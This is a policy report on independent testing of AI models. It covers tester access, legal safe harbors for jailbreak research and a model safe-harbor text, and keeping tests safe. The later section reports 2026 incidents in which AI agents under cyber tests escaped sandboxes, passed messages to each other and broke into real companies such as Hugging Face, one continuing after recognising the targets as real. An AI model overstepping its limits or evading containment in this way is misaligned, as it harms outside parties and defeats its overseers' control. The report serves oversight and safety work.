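| Internal documents | Read filter designs, logs and earlier results | Why a safeguard failed, and whether the company describes it accurately |
| Weights | Retrain the model and examine its workings | What a thief could do with a stolen copy |

A successful attack reveals a flaw at any level of access. The chemist needed only an ordinary account to prove that the assistant could give out dangerous instructions. Failed attacks are more informative when the tester's access allows more attempts. Sixty failures from an ordinary account do not rule out a 5% success rate, but 3,000 failures from a research account make a rate above 0.1% unlikely.

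Government testers often work with fewer safeguards in place. The *Incident Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, describes testing for cyberattacks with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Testers with this access should ask the company which safeguards it has switched off. A model may still refuse requests because of its training after a filter is removed, and a tester may mistake that refusal for a lack of knowledge.

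Internal documents save testers time but can also pass on the company's blind spots. If its engineers assume that nobody will attack through scanned invoices, testers who read the design first may assume the same. The example company could have its testers work for two weeks without documents and then two weeks with them. This would separate the flaws a stranger could find from those an attacker with inside help might exploit.

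Few companies will hand over weights, because a leaked copy cannot be recalled. The tester could instead work on the company's premises, or send a test to the company's computers and get back only the results. In March 2026, NIST announced a project with OpenMined, whose software is designed to let people analyse data they cannot copy. The project is meant to meet both developers' security needs and evaluators' scientific standards. This approach could open the upper levels of access to university researchers, though the company would have to show that its computers ran the agreed test on the right model.

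### Why short tests understate risk

Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in any week. A three-week test would find it 27% of the time, while a group that worked for a year would almost certainly find it (1 − 0.9⁵², or 99.6%). With the three-week test, the company would have a 73% chance of getting a clean report about a system that a patient attacker would defeat.

Ee and colleagues therefore wanted NIST to recommend "adversary simulation", in which testers imitate persistent, well-funded and highly motivated attackers. Few companies will pay for a year of such testing before each release, so the extra access that the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested has to make up for some of the time that testers lack.

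Extra access can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. An expert tester knows which follow-up question to ask and recognises a wrong answer, and a filter turned off for testers may stop most real attackers. A test report should state which kind of attacker the testers most resemble. NIST warns that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting", and still lists as an open question how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards.

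### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

The federal government now has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre, then called CAISI, signed the last three in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre will evaluate models before release and conduct "targeted research" into what they can do and how to secure them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the new agreements also allow tests after release, and that the centre has updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities.

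Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests will take place in classified environments. The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* notes that some may use models with reduced safeguards. The government can thus have much more access than an ordinary customer.

NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to The AI Tea. That figure dates from the announcement in May, so it covers the centre's earlier work and not work under the three new agreements. It also doesn't show how long each test lasted or whether any test led a developer to change a model.

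The centre can publish when it wants to. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released in July, includes results on a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both come from Chinese companies. An American agency can more easily publish bad news about a foreign model than about one whose developer voluntarily gives it early access. According to ABC News, critics also fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry.

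The example company has no such agreement. It can ask CAISSI for one, but it should plan its release around testers it can get.

### Payment, publication and future access

Developers can influence the people who test their systems in three main ways without explicitly threatening them. An evaluator who reports serious flaws may not get the next contract. A company that controls publication can commission ten tests and release only the three that found no problems. A researcher who takes no money may still need the company's permission to do the next study.

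The Federation of American Scientists has proposed handling payment through a federal clearinghouse. Companies that opt in would pay fees, and the clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Auditors would then have little to gain by pleasing a particular developer.

The plan is sound within its limits but, like other voluntary schemes, it may miss the developers that most need testing. The clearinghouse could also face political pressure. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the work under government oversight. Congress would also have to protect the government body overseeing those auditors from political pressure.

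A company can pay a fixed fee whatever the result, agree on several tests at the outset, and have someone outside the product team choose the evaluator, all without waiting for a clearinghouse. Evaluators should disclose what share of their income comes from the developer and its investors, and whether they want to sell more of the same work. Scale, for instance, told FedScoop that it could build similar tests for any other subject the government cares about. An official buying the next benchmark should get a second opinion on whether it is needed, though Scale's statement is no reason to distrust DualChem.

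The contract should let the company remove dangerous details and genuine trade secrets before publishing the tester's report, but not change the conclusions. The company should also publicly list every outside test before it starts, with the tester's name and the general subject. If the company then published only three reports from ten tests, readers could see that seven were missing.

Access should last for a fixed term, perhaps two years, with a short list of reasons for ending it early. Publishing an embarrassing but accurate result should not be one of them. If the manager responsible for the product's reputation also decides on renewals, some researchers will avoid topics that might produce embarrassing results.

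### Vetting without favouring insiders

A company has a good security reason to check people before giving them a model with fewer safeguards. The expertise that makes a chemist a useful tester would also make them unusually dangerous with the safeguards off. Someone who stole a tester's account could do nearly as much damage, so the company needs to know who applicants are and how they store passwords and results.

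The objection to vetting testers is that companies will tend to approve people they already know. A self-taught researcher abroad is harder to check than a former employee or a professor at a famous university, and may be refused simply to save trouble. Applications from people who have criticised the company may take a long time. Over the years, the approved testers could come to share the company's assumptions, and the company would lose the outside view it wanted.

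A company can avoid much of this by vetting people only where the access is dangerous. The customer who found the exposed contracts didn't need to be vetted. An AI company can let anyone test its public product, following CISA's rule for agency websites. An ordinary research account should require little more than a confirmed identity. The company can reserve full checks for people who want access to the model with fewer safeguards.

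For those levels, the company should publish its criteria. The example company might ask for a confirmed identity, relevant skill, a secure place to work and a declaration of financial interests. It should accept a good record of reports as proof of skill, so that someone without a doctorate can qualify by finding two or three serious flaws through the public program. If export law or a classified subject requires citizenship, the company should name the law in its criteria and limit the rule to that work.

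A stronger option is to have a university or a panel of researchers rank the applicants, with the company keeping a veto for specific security reasons that it must give in writing. When more people qualify than the company can support, the selectors could fill some of the places by lot, which would give newcomers a chance against better-known applicants. The company should also publish yearly totals of applications, approvals and vetoes, along with the number of approved testers who had previously worked for it. If 18 of 20 approved testers were former employees, the published criteria would not be working.

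## Protecting testers from account bans and lawsuits

The chemist probably broke the example company's terms of service well before sending the report. The company could thank the chemist, close the account or sue. A tester's risk depends on the company's terms, the federal computer-crime statute, the copyright act and state law.

### Terms of service

Terms of service clearly apply to safeguard testing. A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its AI, and the terms make that list part of a contract. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar research. Companies write these rules to stop criminals, but the rules apply equally to a chemist who wants to report a flaw. The company can close the tester's account, often without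 giving a reason, or sue for breach of contract.

A ban is much more likely than a lawsuit because it takes the company almost no money or effort, yet it can seriously harm the tester. A university chemist, for example, may lose an account needed for unrelated research. Longpre and colleagues write that repeated suspensions without refunds can cost hundreds of dollars, and that blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Boucher, who researches online trust and safety, described being banned by a service in a statement written for the Copyright Office's 2024 proceeding on AI testing.

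### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 broadly forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. It applies more clearly to the customer, who opened another business's contract, than to the chemist, who typed requests into the text box provided for them.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter files or areas that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they properly have. That helps the chemist, but the court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits, so a company could still argue that its terms do so. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal and alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted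 to hacking.

The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in May 2022, when it announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy guides federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

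The customer fits this definition fairly well. The chemist may not, because a model explaining how to make a weapon is not necessarily a "security flaw". In comments to the White House science office, HackerOne (2025) wrote that it had urged the department to protect good-faith AI research into non-security harms, but that officials had not yet done so. Early in 2026, the company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, was still saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

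The department came closest to a statement on AI testing in the copyright proceeding. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that the department's computer crime section backed an exemption for AI research there. That support suggests the section values the research, but it didn't change the charging policy. The department could close most of the gap by adding "or a failure of an AI system's safeguards" to its definition.

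### Section 1201 of the copyright act

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that a filter might count as such a measure and a jailbreak as a way around it. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and in 2023 it received a petition for one covering research on bias in generative AI. The proposal became Class 4, "Generative AI Research", in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

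The Copyright Office rejected the proposed exemption in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes the request as one for "trustworthiness" research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the problems came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would therefore not have restored a banned researcher's account. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had supported an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research. The office's general counsel explained that NTIA looks more at policy, while the office looks at what the statute lets it do.

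The decision did help testers somewhat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the office saw no violation of section 1201 in common AI testing techniques alone, such as prompt injection and jailbreak prompts. The office's reasoning suggests that section 1201 doesn't apply to the chemist's test, but a court could disagree, since the office was explaining a rule and not deciding a lawsuit. Someone who broke the encryption on a copy of the model's weights would also be in a very different legal position from someone who reworded a question.

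The next decision is due by October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), a notice of 28 October 2026 grouped the new proposals into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due by 7 December 2026, opponents' by 22 February 2027 and replies by 22 March 2027. Anyone who wants an AI exemption can check the notice for a class that would cover it. Petitions closed in August, so a proposal that missed this round will probably have to wait three years.

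The exemption for good-faith security research looks likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office lists it in *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider again as a new proposal. Renewed exemptions would last until October 2030.

### State computer-crime laws

Every state has its own computer-crime law, and the definitions vary. Like the federal act, many of these laws depend on whether the person had permission, so they apply more clearly to the customer than to the chemist. The Justice Department's policy does not bind state prosecutors. A state can also be the party that objects. In 2021 Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had pointed out a security flaw in a state website. A company that operates nationally can make the law simpler for testers by granting permission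 under "similar state laws" as well as the federal act.

| Source of risk | Customer who opened another firm's contract | Chemist who got past a safeguard | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Probably a breach | Plainly a breach | The company |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Probably covered, but the 2022 policy helps | Unclear, and so is the policy's protection | The company, others who suffer a loss, federal prosecutors |
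| Section 1201 | Probably not covered, as no technical barrier stood in the way | Not covered by prompts alone, in the Copyright Office's view | Copyright owners, federal prosecutors |
| State law | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | State prosecutors and, in some states, the company |

The customer is therefore at greater risk from hacking law than the chemist, but also has more official protection against it. The chemist mainly risks an account ban, which no federal policy prevents.

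### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues, in the review that Stanford HAI later summarised, examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere for one main AI system from each. They checked whether each company had a program for researchers, a bounty and a safe harbor, and whether it explained how it enforced its policies, gave reasons for its decisions and heard appeals. They also drew on informal discussions with colleagues who test AI systems.

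OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors only for traditional security problems, such as account break-ins. After reading a draft of the study, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research, though the researchers still found the wording ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith. Cohere had no safe harbor, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if the tester immediately reported any forbidden output.

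The team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. One artist lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation, after showing that the generator could reproduce copyrighted images. The team could find an appeals process at only three companies, and Midjourney was one of them, so having a process did not guarantee fair treatment.

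Readers could check the comparison of written policies for themselves. The evidence on suspensions is weaker because the team withheld most details to protect people's identities. It also doesn't show how common suspensions were or why companies imposed them. The discussions may understate the problem because they left out people whom the rules had deterred from testing at all. Those who did test said they avoided the most offensive or dangerous subjects and sometimes shared findings only with friends. Some of this research moved to Llama 2, which people could download and test without an account that Meta could close.

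"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbor would protect them from lawsuits by the company, and a technical safe harbor would protect their accounts. With only the legal promise, a company could still ban a researcher for testing its system.

### What the same companies offer now

According to CyberScoop's early 2026 account of OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI selects outside red-teamers through an application process and commissions their work, which takes some of them as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. Neither arrangement necessarily helps someone who finds a jailbreak without having applied.

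Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Under the policy, testers may do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists. Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. Most of this is reasonable, but "sole purpose" is too strict if applied literally, since an academic usually also wants to write a paper.

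Last August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found jailbreak exclusions at Google DeepMind and Meta, which would probably leave the chemist outside any safe harbor tied to the disclosure policy. The Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney terms need rechecking. A tester should read any company's terms on the day of the test and save a dated copy.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

A company can also adopt a standard promise, such as the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that HackerOne (2026) announced on 20 January 2026. It accompanies HackerOne's 2022 safe harbor for ordinary security research. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorized, agrees not to take legal action over it, and grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if others bring claims over authorized work. The promise covers only AI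 systems that the company owns or controls.

HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, rules out several practices that can make such promises worthless. The company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it should not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. Protection should also apply by default, whether or not the tester accepted certain terms when submitting a report. That last rule would help the example company's customer, who noticed the exposed contracts by chance.

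HackerOne's safe harbor still has gaps. If a company and a tester can't agree on whether the tester acted in good faith, HackerOne tells them to consult best practices and standards, but doesn't name anyone to decide. The commitments in its announcement don't mention account suspensions or appeals. Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't widen a program's scope, so a company could display the badge while excluding all the important jailbreaks from that scope.

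It is also unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. The announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and the Defense Department among HackerOne's customers but does not identify any of them as adopters. New programs get the older safe harbor by default, but customers have to select the AI version. Once they do, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes a hasty withdrawal less likely. Testers can check for the badge on a company's program page.

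HackerOne has a commercial interest in the framework because it offers it to its own customers. Its argument for standard wording is still good, as with CISA's template, but a company can write similar terms itself without buying anything.

### A promise that testers can use

Practice 6.4 of NIST's draft recommends a safe harbor but supplies no text for one. Longpre and colleagues provide model text that the example company could build on. In it, the company authorizes the research under the CFAA and similar state laws, gives up claims under the DMCA, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the testing. It also promises to reinstate researchers whose accounts it has wrongly penalized. Researchers agree to test only systems in scope, report promptly, and avoid damaging systems or invading privacy.

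The company will find it hardest to give up the power to decide whether a tester acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition to be that the company doesn't have sole discretion over this decision. The promise gives the chemist very little protection if the manager whose launch the chemist delayed also judges the chemist's motives. A small company could pay a law professor or retired judge a fixed yearly fee to settle the few cases that it and a tester can't resolve.

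An organization's lawyers may worry that waiving the terms of service would let people ignore every rule. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, handles this with a "limited exemption" from its site policies for research under its bounty program. It also promises not to pursue good-faith or accidental violations. Covering accidents matters because even careful testers make mistakes, and they would have a reason to hide a mistake if it ended their protection.

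The example company could adapt this text:

> We authorize you, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, to test the systems in our scope statement if you act in good faith and follow our disclosure policy. We will not sue you for this testing, including under section 1201 of the copyright act, or report you to the police for it. If our terms of service forbid something that this policy allows, this policy applies. You act in good faith if you test in order to find, understand or report a flaw, do no more than you need to show it, try to avoid harm, and report promptly. You may also be paid, or write about your work. An honest mistake does not end your protection if you stop and tell us. We will not close or restrict your account because of testing that this policy allows. If our automatic systems suspend it by mistake, you can write to our appeals address,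 and within three working days a person will either restore it or give you the reason in writing. If you disagree, an independent reviewer will decide within 30 days whether you acted in good faith, and we will accept the decision. You may publish your findings 90 days after you report them, or earlier if we agree. We may ask you to leave out details that would help someone cause serious harm, but we will not ask you to hide that the flaw exists, or punish you for criticising us. If someone else takes legal action over testing that followed this policy, we will confirm in writing that we authorized it. We cannot give permission on behalf of other people or prevent a prosecution. If we change this policy, the new version will apply only to later testing.

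The 90 days are the usual waiting period in the researchers' model, and the 30 days come from their proposal for appeals. The shorter deadline of three working days also matters, because a doctoral student whose account stays closed for a month may miss a conference or run out of funding. If only one person at the company can restore accounts, the company should promise a deadline it can meet even when that person is on holiday.

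Clear authorization can also help the company. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, so good-faith research may not count as a data breach the company must report. The company should get legal advice before relying on this. Even if the law doesn't require the company to report the access, the business whose contract the customer opened may well want to know about it.

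### What the company cannot waive

A company that gives up its own claims against a tester still cannot stop a prosecution. Its authorization may help the tester considerably, because the main question under the CFAA is whether the person had permission. It helps much less when the content itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some places it can be a crime to knowingly ask a model for certain material, especially images, even for red-teaming. A company that invited people to test whether its model makes sexual images of children could not remove that risk for them.

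Paying testers can also increase their legal risk. Violating section 1201 can be a crime if done wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and a bounty might look like financial gain. This is another reason for the company to authorize the testing beforehand instead of promising to overlook it.

Third parties keep their own rights to act against testers. If the chemist's jailbreak made the assistant flood a supplier's website with orders, the supplier could sue, just as people have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. A firm whose model reads invoices for the example company could also enforce its own terms. Before GitHub shares even anonymous details of a report with an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. The example company could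 reduce the risk to testers by doing the same with its suppliers, and could ask for the commitment in their contracts before anyone finds a flaw.

Only governments can offer protection against prosecution. A policy like the Justice Department's from 2022 is a quick way to do this, but Longpre and colleagues think a guarantee may need a statute. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to take the safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed law on social media research, and extend it to generative AI. They also report that several companies said they would not change their practices until the government compelled them to. If that is still true, publishing a model promise will persuade only the companies that were already willing, and officials will need a contract condition or a law to get the others to follow.

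### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Companies have good reason to fear that criminals will pose as testers to get safe harbor protection. Suppose the example company catches someone asking for a nerve agent recipe, and the person replies that it was only a test. The request may be identical to the chemist's. If the company must keep the account open while it investigates, an attacker gains several more days with the assistant.

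Klyman and colleagues answer that testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules. This goes too far, because some attackers lack the skill to find their own jailbreaks, and a jailbreak may keep working for months after someone reports it. A software company, by comparison, can often fix a security vulnerability before the details become public. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that the trade-off needs more evidence and better engagement with counterarguments.

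The objection is weak against the legal promise because protection depends on what people do, not who they say they are. A criminal who uses the recipe, sells it or never reports the flaw gets no protection. A possible lawsuit for breach of contract is also unlikely to deter someone planning a chemical attack. The company can extend this promise to everyone, including people like the customer, who had no plan to test anything.

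Protecting testers from account bans is riskier than protecting them from lawsuits, because closing an account can stop an attack in progress. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register before they start, giving their names, affiliations, account details, subject, timetable and the parts of the usage policy they expect to violate. When the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if there was none. If there was one, they would check that the institution was recognised, that the requests matched the plan, and that the researcher had followed the disclosure policy. If they still had doubts, they could suspend the account and then contact the researcher's supervisor.

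A registered study of chemical weapons would explain a chemist's questions about toxic compounds, but not a sudden interest in breaking into a power station. An attacker could also register, perhaps with a stolen university account. Registration should therefore leave all safeguards on and only require a person to review the case before the company closes the account. The company should still be free to suspend an account immediately if it sees signs of a real attack.

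Like vetting, registration could favour people at well-known institutions. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and nonprofit groups approve their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. They cite the University of Michigan's role as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. This would save the company work, but they admit it could fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics. The example company should also let independent testers register by confirming their identity and submitting a short plan.

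People who didn't register can still appeal after a suspension. Staff often have better evidence by then, because they can see whether the person reported the flaw, how many dangerous answers they collected, and whether they stopped once they had shown the flaw existed. A chemist who reports a flaw after 20 conversations is more credible than someone who has 300 conversations about one recipe and reports nothing. The workload can be manageable. If a company suspends 400 accounts a year and 60 of their owners say they were testing, spending two hours on each case would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time.

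## Keeping tests from causing harm

Testing a capable AI can do harm in two ways. First, an agent under test may get into systems whose owners never agreed to take part. A company can authorize tests only of its own systems, and in 2026 several tests went beyond them. Second, a successful test may produce knowledge that helps an attacker, such as working weapon instructions or a previously unknown software flaw. The chemist's conversations pose only the second risk, but a test of an agent's hacking ability poses both.

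### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test ran in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), with some safeguards switched off to show the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

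OpenAI meant the sandbox to have no internet access, but agents inside it could fetch software from an internal service that was connected to the internet. They used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online and look for answers to their tasks. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers, took log-in credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

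Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own test was the cause. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI connected the break-in to its test and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in the software service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI reports that the on-call responders saw no need to stop it and advised accordingly. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, the company took it offline for repairs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later. The unknown flaws were hard to foresee, and the decisions to continue and to restart were easier to get right, though the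 people making them did not know what the messages meant.

The test itself also encouraged bad behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents kept trying riskier methods on tasks they could not solve. One agent questioned in its written reasoning whether attacking Hugging Face was within its task. Another agent posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorization.

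OpenAI paused some of its training, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the models' behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

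### Anthropic, Meta and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that helps developers test models' hacking ability. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text.

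Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did. OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, but in these tests there was no barrier to break. The consequences varied:

- In four runs the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of its data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the systems as real in all four runs, but it carried on.
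- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. It stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, nor had the two victims Anthropic could reach. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found suspicious runs in its review, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

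Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have caught this. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Trying to open an outside web page from each test machine would have taken minutes and revealed the open connection before the first run.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a capture-the-flag test and exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which by this account left the connection open by mistake. A person familiar with the matter told Mann of The Information that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). The Information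 broke the story and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). Meta did not name the victim. In a letter that month, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it decides to reduce safeguards for a test.

Both accounts of Irregular's mistake come from its customers, so they are weak evidence of how much it was to blame. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. That is the better rule for a developer, because a company that hands over a model with reduced safeguards can check the connection itself, no matter who set up the machines.

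There may be other cases. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds Google to the list of companies whose models escaped, and reports that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible over the summer. That number is a guess, but a developer can overlook an escape for three months, as Anthropic did.

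### Applying the October key practices

In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary key practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, so they apply to a firm like Irregular as well as to its customers.

OpenAI's case clearly fits the agencies' definition of an SI control incident. Anthropic's is less clear, because the definition requires "uninstructed" actions, and Anthropic had told its models to break into a target without limiting where they could look. The NSA's own announcement (2026) uses a simpler test, significant actions "outside of the user's intent", which all three companies' cases meet. The example company should use the simpler wording in its incident policy, so that staff don't spend the first hour arguing about whether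 they have an incident. It should also record near-misses, such as an open connection that somebody finds before an agent does.

The table lists the most relevant practices for each failure and a suggested way to divide the work in a contract. If a developer runs its own test, a separate team should take on the tester's role.

| Failure | Key practice | Developer's duty | Tester's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
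| Open internet connection (Anthropic, Meta) | 1.5: allow only listed connections, through a monitored gateway | Check the connection before releasing the model to the tester | Close it and show that it is closed on every machine |
| Unknown flaws in a shared service (OpenAI) | 1.8 and 1.9: expect agents to find flaws; attack the controls before relying on them | Pay for the attack and fix what it finds | Try to break out of the sandbox |
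| Messages between agents (OpenAI) | 1.2: use machines once and limit communication | Search agents' records for messages | Wipe or replace machines after each run |
| No stated limit on targets (Anthropic) | 1.3: give agents clear bounds | Put the limits in the instructions | List the targets and check that no real firm shares their names |
| An alert that did not stop the test (OpenAI) | 2.1 and 6: score severity; shut down undesired activity | Name someone who can stop the test at any hour | Stop first and ask afterwards |
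| A restart before containment was sound (OpenAI) | 7: verify containment before resuming | Have an executive approve the restart | Show that the repair works |
| Victims who did not know (Anthropic) | 2.3 and 8: receive reports; coordinate with affected parties | Tell the victim and help with repairs | Tell the developer at once and keep the logs |

Practice 1.5 alone would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It would have helped OpenAI less, because OpenAI already sent its agents' downloads through a controlled service. Single-use machines and a firmer rule for stopping would have protected OpenAI better. In a separate run, another OpenAI model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

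Monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI to restrain AI. METR's president told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on it because there is too much data for people to read. A sensible approach is to use software to scan everything, enforce the network limits with ordinary code, and have a person decide whether to continue.

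Most outside testers need little of this. The chemist needed no sandbox to type questions into a chat window. A tester who lets the example company's assistant browse or place orders needs a practice site, and one who tests an agent's hacking ability needs all the controls in the table.

### Findings that would help an attacker

The best protection against the second danger is to avoid producing the dangerous knowledge at all. Just as testers can use a harmless compound in place of a chemical weapon, they can test biology skills by asking for help growing or modifying a harmless laboratory microbe. For hacking, the target can be a practice program with planted flaws. A hacking test with a harmless target can still be unsafe, though, because the model can attack something else, as it did at Hugging Face.

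Hacking tests can also turn up real flaws that nobody was looking for. OpenAI reported one of the flaws in its software service to the maker on 6 July, the day after taking the service offline. A tester should report such flaws to the maker without waiting for the test to end, since the maker's other customers may be exposed.

Sometimes a tester cannot avoid a dangerous result, as with the chemist, whose report concerned real instructions for a real weapon. The tester should then stop at the first working answer and record the wording of the request, the model version, the date, and the numbers of attempts and successes, but not keep the answer. The example company already has the conversation in its logs, so the chemist can send its reference number and delete the local copy. The company must then exempt that conversation from routine deletion. It can repeat the request, have software count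 the successes, and save a single answer for its expert to judge. If the model runs on the tester's own computer, the company has no logs, so the tester has to keep one encrypted copy of the answer.

The jailbreak wording needs as much protection as the recipe, because anyone who has it can get the recipe again, and perhaps other recipes. The company should publish an encryption key, which lets anyone lock a message that only the company can open. It should also offer a form that applies the key automatically, because few chemists will install special software to report a flaw.

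Inside the company, the ordinary ticket should show only a case number, the severity and the product. The sealed part can go to two people, one who understands the chemistry and one who can change the filter, with a named substitute for each. The system should log each time someone opens the sealed part. A biologist doesn't need to read the chemistry cases, and neither does a manager who only wants to know whether the repair is finished.

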